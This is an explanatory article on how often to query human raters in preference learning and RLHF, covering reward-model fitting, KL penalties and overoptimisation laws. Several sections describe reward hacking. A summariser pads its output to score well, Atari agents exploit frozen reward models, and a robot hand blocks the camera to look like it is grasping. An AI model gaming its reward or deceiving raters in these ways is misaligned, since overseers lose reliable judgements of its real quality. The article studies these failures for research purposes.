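# Querying human raters at intervals in interactive preference learning

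## The training loop and what querying at intervals means

Interactive preference learning trains a system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for one, such as summarising an article or making a simulated robot do a backflip. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. The same idea applies to robot control and to interactive evolutionary search, where a program generates new designs from the ones a person picks.

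The system being trained is the policy, a rule that produces an output, such as a text or a movement, for each situation. A rater is a person who judges those outputs, usually by answering which of two is better. Each question, together with its answer, is called a comparison. Training needs far more outputs than people can judge, so a second model learns to predict the raters' answers and supplies judgments in their place. The raters then need to answer questions only at intervals, and someone has to decide how often.

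*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to systems that learned directly from a person's rewards, advice or criticism. *PEBBLE* (2021), a paper on training simulated robots, points out that several of these early systems assumed feedback was available at all times. Some learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback, which rules out tasks such as Atari games that can take thousands of hours of play to learn.

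In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the policy using a learned model of people's preferences, and asked people about less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this separation of human feedback from policy training as one of the distinguishing features of RLHF. Training does not stop to wait for the person, who need not be there continuously.

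### One turn of the loop

Take an invented team that is training a language model to summarise articles. One turn of its training loop has five steps.

1. The policy writes two summaries of each article in a batch.
2. Raters read each article and pick the better of its two summaries.
3. The team fits a reward model to the answers. This model gives every summary a single score, and fitting pushes the scores of the preferred summaries above those of the rejected ones.
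4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its summaries earn higher scores. No rater takes part.
5. The team returns to step 1 with the adjusted policy, or stops.

Steps 1 and 2 make up a round, in which raters answer a batch of comparisons. The interval is the policy training in step 4, which lasts until the next round.

Implementations of the training loop vary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser at OpenAI by showing raters four candidate summaries at a time, so that raters could compare more summaries for each article they read. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, rater queries and model fitting in parallel, with each process passing its latest results to the next.

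### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters are predicted to split evenly. If A leads by 1, they are predicted to prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so developers usually shift the scores to average zero.

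Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so answers the model rated as unlikely change the scores more.

Raters also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of preferring an option at 95%, however much higher that option scores. For robots, they summed the scores over every step of each short video clip and compared the two sums.

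A preference model predicts which output raters would prefer, and a reward model is one kind. Other kinds take both outputs together and predict the preferred one directly, without scoring each separately.

### How far the policy has moved

A reward model learns from the outputs that raters saw. As step 4 changes the policy, the policy begins to produce outputs unlike those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The usual safeguard is a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the one that training started from.

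The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy can be estimated from summaries the policy writes. Each summary has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many summaries, estimates the KL divergence in units called nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the policy's summaries are typically twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, the divergence is about 0.7 nats.

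In training, the policy then maximises

score − β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

where β sets the price of moving away. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β as they went, to hold the divergence near 6 nats on a task of writing vivid descriptions and near 10 nats on a task of writing cheerful text. Ten nats sounds enormous, since it corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 22,000. Spread over the 24 tokens (word pieces) that their policy wrote each time, it comes to a factor of about 1.5 per token.

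A KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing the reference policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) penalise distance from a running average of the policy's own parameters. This average follows the policy during training, so a small divergence from it shows that the policy has changed slowly in recent steps, but the policy may still be far from where it started.

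### Asking once, in rounds, or continually

Asghari and colleagues compare three ways of collecting comparisons:

- Offline collection puts all the questions before policy training begins. Every output that raters see comes from the starting policy.
- Periodic collection uses a few separate rounds. After each one the developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far and train the policy, and the new policy supplies the outputs for the next round.
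- Online collection asks continually in small batches, 64 comparisons at a time in their experiments. Each batch brings a small adjustment to the reward model and then to the policy.

Periodic and online collection differ by degree, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) counts learning from large, infrequent batches as a form of online learning. It calls this "iterative RLHF" and distinguishes it from updating the policy after every comparison. Ziegler and colleagues called their own collection online because answers arrived throughout policy training, although they fitted the reward model only 20 times. What they called "batched" collection is periodic collection. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early industrial case in which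 Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave crowdworkers a new model on a weekly schedule.

The size of a round varies just as much. In the periodic runs of Asghari and colleagues, a round was 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 comparisons. That is more than the invented team's entire budget of 20,000 comparisons, which would take its ten raters about 333 hours in total at one minute each.

| Collection | Rounds | Comparisons per round | Rating time per round | Each rater's share of a round |
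|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 | 20,000 | 333 hours | 33 hours |
| Periodic | 4 | 5,000 | 83 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Online | about 312 | 64 | 64 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

The raters spend a total of 333 hours in each case, but they judge samples from different policies. With offline collection, all 20,000 comparisons use samples from the starting policy. That number falls to 5,000 with four rounds, and to only the first 64 with online collection.

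### The four parts of feedback load

The load on raters has four parts: the number of comparisons, the minutes each one takes, the number of rounds, and the hours raters spend on call, whether or not a question is waiting. Reports of "feedback efficiency" often include only the number of comparisons. Lowering one part can easily raise another.

The time a comparison takes depends heavily on the material. Contractors who judged one- to two-second clips for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed professional annotators on pairs of chatbot replies and found an average of 56 to 57 seconds, with long pauses removed, so one minute is a reasonable assumption for text of moderate length. One minute is far too low for long answers about a source document. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained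 Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured 419 seconds for such a comparison. At that pace, the team's 333 hours would allow fewer than 2,900 comparisons.

Small questions take less time each, but a team needs more of them. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs of a robot's behaviour. By switching to short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They also found a limit to shortening. Raters needed a while to grasp what any clip showed, so very short clips wasted their attention, and the researchers settled on the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. On text, a longer question can be the better bargain:

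- CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked as well as choosing between two answers. This took 455 seconds, 9% more than the choice alone, and yielded about ten training pairs where the choice yields one. A language model made the extra pairs by rewriting the disliked passages, and no person compared the results, so ten such pairs need not be worth ten human comparisons.
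- *Beyond Labels* (2026) tested questions that ask people to rank several items or pick one from a set. Accuracy rose faster per question than with simple labels, but answering time grew in proportion to the number of items, and more steeply for ranking.
- Spoken reasons are expensive. In the study by He and colleagues they added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, which would cut the team's 20,000 comparisons to between 3,300 and 3,600.

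The number of rounds is another separate choice. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the annotators' workload with "lazy" updates, which change the policy only occasionally, and uses a different technique to choose informative questions. Fewer rounds also reduce computation. In the periodic method of Asghari and colleagues, each round resets the reward model and the policy to their initial state and trains them on all the data collected so far. For the invented team, four rounds would mean fitting reward models to 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 comparisons, or 50,000 in total. The same procedure over 312 rounds would process about 3.1 million. Online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

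Calendar time can limit data collection before money does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large reward-model project, reports that a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, at an estimated 10 to 70 US cents each. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons would take seven to ten weeks and cost between $2,000 and $14,000.

Time on call is the part that published results are most likely to leave out, because many experiments use a simulated rater, a program that stands in for a person. Asghari and colleagues used one, and so did *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Unlike a program, people can't answer immediately at any hour, and keeping them available can cost more than their answers. If the invented team needed half an hour of policy training between online rounds, each of its ten raters would spend 33 hours rating and about 155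 hours waiting. With four rounds, the raters could go home between rounds.

A queue of questions removes most of the waiting. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 unanswered questions in front of their raters and paused policy training whenever the answers fell behind schedule. At a minute each, 1,000 questions take nearly 17 hours to rate. But by the time raters judge an output, the policy has changed, so the team loses some of the freshness it chose online collection for.

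Having raters watch continuously and answer when they choose can also improve their answers. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, placed 44 people in a virtual workshop with a robot and asked whether it kept enough distance. One group answered a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered. The other could give feedback at any time, so they had to watch the robot throughout. The prompted group gave more answers, 9.2 on average against 5.2, with no clear difference in mental effort. But the unprompted answers much more closely matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have made those answers more favourable. No policy was trained on either set of answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the unprompted ones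 would have produced a better robot.

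## How a preference model goes wrong while no one is asked

Between rounds of queries, the reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps changing. The reward model's predictions can therefore get worse even if the raters' standards stay the same. One cause is distribution shift, which occurs when the policy starts to produce outputs unlike any that raters have judged. The other is selection, because training favours outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Both can lead to overoptimisation, in which further training raises the reward model's score while people's real approval falls.

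### Outputs the reward model never saw

Suppose each article given to the invented team's summariser contains four facts worth reporting, and each fact takes about 20 words to state. The starting policy writes summaries of 40 to 80 words with no filler. Raters' approval rises by 1 point for each fact and would fall by half a point for every 20 words of filler.

In the first round, the summary with more facts is also always longer, so the raters' answers could equally well reflect a preference for facts or for length. Length is easier to detect, so the reward model learns to give 1 point for every 20 words. The policy then learns to write longer summaries, and anything it adds after 80 words is padding.

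| Summary | Facts | Filler | Reward model's score | Raters' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words, before training | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 80 words | 4 | none | 4 | 4 |
| 120 words | 4 | 40 words | 6 | 3 |
| 160 words | 4 | 80 words | 8 | 2 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the 160-word summary over the 80-word one 98% of the time, but they would actually choose it 12% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that real policies trained at OpenAI also wrote very long answers, even where a short one would have been better.

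Asking more questions about the starting policy's summaries would not help the team, because none of them contains filler. A few padded examples might not be enough either. A reward model can rarely match human preferences exactly, so training looks for the one with the smallest average loss over the comparisons collected. If 1 starting summary in 1,000 were padded, misjudging it would add almost nothing to that average. Once half of the policy's summaries are padded, the same mistake adds a lot to the average loss on comparisons between them, and a different reward model would fit best.

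Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this gap can remain even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. The fitted reward model is generally the best available only for the first policy update. They correct for this by giving more weight to old comparisons whose outputs resemble the policy's current ones.

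### Errors that score well

Choosing the highest-scoring output can mislead a team even when every output is of a familiar kind. Suppose the starting policy writes 16 summaries of one article and the team keeps the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. The summaries' quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors are independent of quality, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

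The winning summary will score about 2.5 above average, but only 1.25 of that is quality and the rest is error in its favour. The errors cancel out over all 16 summaries, but not for the winner, because a summary is more likely to win if the reward model overrates it. According to Gao and colleagues, when quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

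Under that rule, a higher score still means higher quality on average. The summaries are not as good as their scores indicate, but more selection never makes them worse. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so such simple errors could not fully explain the drop. They attribute most of it to outputs outside the reward model's training data.

Both causes contribute in the padding example. The reward model overrated filler before the policy had written any, and training then moved the policy toward filler because it scored well. If the policy had changed at random, it might never have produced much filler, and it would have produced underrated outputs as well as overrated ones.

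### Training after the questions stop

In early experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues compared their usual method, which asked questions throughout training, with a version that asked them all at the beginning. A simulated rater answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The version that asked everything at the beginning performed poorly, and they concluded that its reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

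In the table-tennis game Pong, agents trained with human ratings collected only at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score. They played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of shots without end. The researchers did not test why. A plausible reason is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips showed far more losing than scoring. A language model usually starts out much more capable than an untrained Pong player, so asking raters only at the start may not fail as badly for language models.

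A reward model can also fail after training on good play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained agents and reward models together on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start.

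In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and its predicted reward rose as its game score collapsed. When the rater kept answering questions during training, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips, and the rater could mark it down. Scores still sometimes dropped during this training, especially when the answers contained errors, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

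More recent tests had better results, although they cover different tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct a flawed reward function. When the researchers froze the corrected functions and trained new policies on them, the policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for far more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the function. The paper therefore recommends training for the same number of steps in both stages.

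*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a frozen judge that remained reliable throughout a training run. The judge estimated whether a small language model's answers were correct, and the researchers checked its estimates against an answer key the judge had no access to. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Answers grew longer without earning more reward. This is good evidence that a reward model need not fail as soon as the policy changes, but the test was mild. The run was short, the questions had definite answers, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all right or all wrong, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

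### The overoptimisation law

Gao and colleagues measured how real quality changes as a policy trains against a fixed reward model. Human answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated rater and treated its scores as the truth. They used these scores to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. After setting aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing, they fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the simulated rater's scores for the policies' outputs.

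For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is the gain in the simulated rater's score, log is the natural logarithm and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. For best-of-n sampling the law was R(d) = d(a − bd), with its own constants. The researchers chose that form from data reaching about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10.

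To find where quality peaks in reinforcement learning, set the slope of R to zero:

a − b log d − b = 0

log d = a/b − 1

d = exp(a/b − 1)

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. Squaring this gives a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL divergence | d | Gain | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 2.2 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 nats | 3.2 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 nats | 4.5 | 1.79 | 100% |
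| 40 nats | 6.3 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 nats | 8.9 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 148 nats | 12.2 | 0 | 0% |

The last column depends only on the ratio of a policy's KL divergence to the divergence at the peak, not on a or b. Stopping at half the peak divergence gives up about 5% of the gain, stopping at a quarter gives up 15%, and going to four times the peak divergence loses 38%. A team unsure where the peak lies therefore has good reason to stop early.

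The law cannot be exact for very short intervals. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which would mean that the first tiny change to a policy improves it at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues point this out, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

The logarithm is not essential either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The logarithmic law fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d like the one for best-of-n sampling. If the quadratic is right, the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaks, whereas under the logarithmic law 62% of the peak gain would remain.

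### Measuring an interval by KL divergence

The same number of training steps can move a policy by very different amounts. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy that reached 5 nats after 1,000 steps would reach 20 after 2,000 and 80 after 4,000. With the constants above, the second thousand steps would improve the policy, and the next two thousand would more than undo that improvement.

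In these experiments, a stronger penalty slowed the policy's movement, but the simulated rater's score at any given KL divergence was about the same. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Scores for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also peaked at nearly the same divergence. KL divergence is therefore a better guide than step count to when the next round is due.

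The policy from which d is measured also matters. In these experiments the reward models learned from the starting policy's outputs, so d measured how far the policy had moved from the one that produced their training data. After a second round of comparisons, it is natural to measure d from the policy that supplied the newest ones.

KL divergence is still an imperfect measure. A policy can change its wording in ways raters don't care about, which increases the divergence without affecting quality. A small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Reinforcement learning also produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit found with one method shouldn't be applied to the other.

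A limit may not carry over between model sizes either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia language models with an objective that encourages varied output and does not penalise leaving the reference policy. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models showed no immediate collapse. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the peak stayed steady across two policy sizes, though the training objective was different.

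### Why the constants do not carry over

The peak's position is very sensitive to b. With a held at 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, and raising b to 0.5 moves it to about 7. Gao and colleagues found that b fell as reward models grew larger, and that both constants varied with the amount of data, so even a perfect estimate of a and b would apply only to a similar reward model.

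Replacing the simulated rater with people changes more than that:

- The simulated rater never contradicted itself. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite three language-model projects in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time.
- The simulated rater and the smaller reward models were all language models of similar design, and may share mistakes. A shared mistake doesn't count as a loss of quality in this kind of experiment.
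- People can approve of something that only looks right. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to move between the camera and an object, because raters watching a flat image thought it was grasping the object. When a program's score is the truth by definition, this gap can't appear.

A team can assume the curve will have the same shape, with early gains and a later fall, but it would need its own raters' judgements to find the peak.

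### How far a set of comparisons can stretch

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation, but they could not find a clean rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

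√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning starts with choosing the best of n random outputs. This uses at most log n nats, so an allowance of K nats limits how selective the policy can be. If quality is normally distributed, the winner's expected lead grows roughly as the square root of log n. The comparisons set a second limit, and the lower of the two determines the gain. Each comparison involves two outputs, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M outputs, and the policy can't reliably choose a better one than the best of those.

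K should therefore grow with log M, which rises very slowly. If the invented team asked 20,000 questions about its starting policy instead of 5,000, log M would rise only from 8.5 to 9.9, so four times the rating work would justify about 1.4 more nats of policy training. These figures are too high for a real team, because the full theory also discounts comparisons irrelevant to the current prompt.

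Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter simulated rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality and still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the answers. For the smallest reward models, a gain proportional to log M fitted about equally well. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, without training a policy or using human raters.

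All the comparisons in the experiment came from one unchanged policy, and the theory assumes that nobody chooses new questions based on earlier answers. The rule therefore describes offline collection. Under this rule, a team has little reason to expect that buying more comparisons of old outputs would make the safe interval much longer. Aouad and colleagues leave to later work whether the same money would achieve more if spent on new outputs.

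### When the policy shapes its own training data

Querying raters frequently creates a different risk, because the policy generates the outputs that its next reward model learns from. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates become more common in the data, while features it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied outputs, feedback can no longer easily correct the reward model.

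Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the invented team's starting summaries opens with the article's main caveat, and raters would prefer such a summary to an ordinary one 60% of the time. A round of 5,000 comparisons will include about ten between the two kinds. With so few, caveat-first summaries could by chance win only four, and the reward model would then score them about 0.4 below ordinary ones, although their true score is about 0.4 above.

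What happens next depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Fully trained on the penalised objective, a policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.2 and all other summaries scoring the same, three outcomes are possible for the next round:

| First-round result | Caveat-first summaries afterwards | Useful comparisons in the next 5,000 |
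|---|---|---|
| 4 wins in 10, underrated | 0.013% | about 1 |
| 6 wins in 10, rated correctly | 0.75% | about 75 |
| 8 wins in 10, overrated | 51% | about 2,500 |

Raters get 2,500 chances to correct the overrated summary but only about one to correct the underrated one. Errors that make a good feature look bad can therefore survive for many rounds, because the feature almost never appears. Overrating can also become hard to correct if the policy moves further. With β at 0.1, the overrated opening would appear in 99.9% of summaries, and the next round would again contain only about ten useful comparisons.

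Long intervals between queries can make the data narrower. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023) kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, trained between collections of new clips. They then froze each reward model and used it to train new robots. With longer training between collections, the original robot performed better, but the reward model was worse at training new ones.

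This may be because nearly all the clips compared with the most training showed high-reward behaviour, so the reward model had learned little about the stages between bad running and good. The clips covered the range of behaviour more evenly with the least training. McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in simpler tasks with few possible states, so it may not be general.

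In one of those simpler tasks, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents mostly stayed in that room, so the comparisons contained little about the other one, and some reward models wrongly gave parts of it high scores. Some new agents trained on a single reward model then earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the false high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

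Casper and colleagues describe the choice of interval as a balance. An interval that is too short wastes information in the answers the team already has, while one that is too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The HalfCheetah results complicate this choice, because a team that chose its interval only by the original robot's performance would have picked the one that produced the worst reward model for training a new robot.

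## Deciding how many rounds to hold

A team with a fixed number of comparisons can collect them all in one round or spread them over hundreds. Extra rounds let raters judge more recent outputs, but each one requires training the policy again and going back to the raters. Researchers working on language models have used between one and about 3,000 rounds, and their recommendations also vary widely.

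### Online and offline collection in 2019

In an early test on language models, Ziegler and colleagues found that how many rounds to hold depends on the task. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with both online and offline collection. In two of their tasks, which tested style, the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid description. After 5,000 comparisons, online and offline collection did equally well on cheerfulness, and raters chose the online version 52% of the time on description.

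On summarisation, with 60,000 comparisons, online collection did better. Raters preferred its summaries for 65% of news articles. For Reddit posts, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table of results.

The main doubt about this lead is that results can differ between training runs. The choice of articles is a smaller concern, because each percentage in the table rests on 1,024 articles or posts and could shift by only about 3 points either way. Online collection also led by 3 points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues warned that this gap might be largely noise, because repeating runs with human raters is expensive. The noise can be large. Their Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although twice the data should not make a summariser worse.

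The result also reflects the raters' tastes. The online summariser mostly copied whole sentences from its source, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. They may have liked copied sentences because these are quick to check and usually accurate. The 64% therefore shows that online collection suited these raters better, but it may not have produced better summaries. However, the researchers did notice that the offline summariser often got facts wrong.

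They suggested that online collection made no difference on the style tasks because these need so little data. The KL penalty may have contributed by keeping the style policies close to the starting policy.

### The case for separate batches

Despite the better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided against online collection for their future work. They had run into three difficulties:

- Rating, reward-model fitting and policy training ran together as one distributed system. It took longer to build, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
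- The researchers could not easily work on one part at a time. To find a fault they often switched to offline collection, fixed it and switched back.
- Quality control could not keep up. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, tested them with hidden questions whose answers its trusted raters agreed on. The hidden questions used the starting policy's outputs, so they looked less and less like the real ones as training went on. By the time Scale caught a careless rater, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model.

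They recommended periodic collection instead. Each batch could take much longer to come back, which would leave time to check the raters before anyone uses their answers.

They had not tested this themselves, but they cited an earlier dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which batched and online training performed about equally in simulation. Their own experiment may also have been unfair to slower collection. They had expected to need online answers, so they demanded fast turnaround from raters even for the offline runs. Quality control in those runs was therefore hurried, without the benefit of fresher outputs.

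### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Two of the best-known projects of the following years settled on rounds of about a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages. Crowdworkers talked to a chat model and chose between two replies at each turn. They first judged replies from the initial models, then replies that an early preference model had picked as the best of several. In the last stage, they judged replies from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly every week.

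Each improved policy wrote better replies, so the preference model learned from later comparisons to tell good replies from very good ones, a pairing that was rare in the early data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained this way to those trained only on the earlier data. Differences in dataset size and training settings could have accounted for part of this preference, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that held both fixed.

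Meta's Llama 2 project of 2023 also ran on a weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. It began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mix as it added each week's answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites both projects as evidence that repeated rounds can greatly improve a model, but notes that not all of their data and training details are public. The projects support holding repeated rounds but do not show that a week is the best interval.

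Updating a language model takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to hold a few large rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses large batches for this reason. Training time is also a constraint in *CoRe* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites video search queries. The developers retrain the system every week to follow users' changing interests, so they can only use training methods that fit within the weekly cycle. Its comparisons come from reward scores rather than human raters, so its schedule does not depend on raters' working hours.

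The number of rounds in a weekly schedule depends on how fast the raters work. The invented team's ten raters could answer all 20,000 comparisons in about one working week, so there would be only one round. At the slower pace of the Skywork annotators, the same comparisons would fill seven to ten weekly rounds.

### Eight rounds or three thousand

The strongest case for asking far more often comes from Asghari and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 comparisons. They tested four methods:

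- Offline collection used one round.
- Periodic collection used rounds of 25,600 comparisons, about eight in all.
- Online collection updated both models after every batch of 64, or about 3,125 times.
- Information-directed exploration did the same, but also chose which pair of replies to ask about.

A much larger model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human raters. It scored both replies, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and chose between the replies at random according to that probability. The researchers also used this model to measure each policy's win rate. Averaged over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, the win rate was the probability that the model would prefer the policy's reply to the starting policy's.

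All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline collection achieved with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported two- to fivefold reductions on a narrower range of prompts.

### Preventing collapse

Frequent updating used to risk a collapse in performance. Asghari and colleagues saw this happen after some number of batches when they ran earlier online methods. Returning to a policy saved before the collapse, or training with smaller steps, limited the damage but gave worse results than their own method. They also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline collection but much worse than online collection with a reward model.

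Their remedy is a small addition to the training signal. For a reply A compared with a reply B, the signal is

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance, then without the nudge A receives +0.30 and B receives −0.30. With ε at 0.02, A receives +0.32 and B receives −0.28.

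Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse, but not why. One possible reason is that discouraging a reply shifts probability towards other texts, including poor ones that the policy rarely writes and the reward model has never scored. Making the encouragement slightly stronger than the discouragement would counteract that shift.

### Choosing the pair to ask about

In both online methods, the policy generates sixteen replies to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. Plain online collection shows the rater a random pair. Information-directed exploration adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicts the rater's choice, and shows the rater the pair on which those predictions vary most.

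If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that A wins, the variance of their predictions is zero. The pair is probably close to a tie, and the reward model would learn little from an answer. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16, and an answer is evidence about which half is right.

In one example from the paper, the model had to judge whether a sentence about water in food was positive or negative in tone. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A team that picks two replies at random will sometimes pay a rater to choose between two replies that mean the same thing.

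The tenfold saving comes from using this selection together with frequent updating. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method and credit both changes with large improvements, but they quantify only the combined gain.

Comparing their periodic and online results would not isolate the effect of the number of rounds either, because the methods differ in other ways. The online policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen replies, while the offline and periodic policies train on random pairs. The online policy also trains on an extra batch of prompts that no rater sees. Since the researchers tuned each method separately by trial and error, some of the apparent benefit of frequent rounds may come from better policy training.

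The periodic runs are also of little help to a team with 20,000 comparisons, because after that many comparisons the runs were still in their first round, in which raters compared only outputs from the starting policy.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion collected offline. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. To obtain it, they fitted the win rate after n comparisons with the curve

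w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

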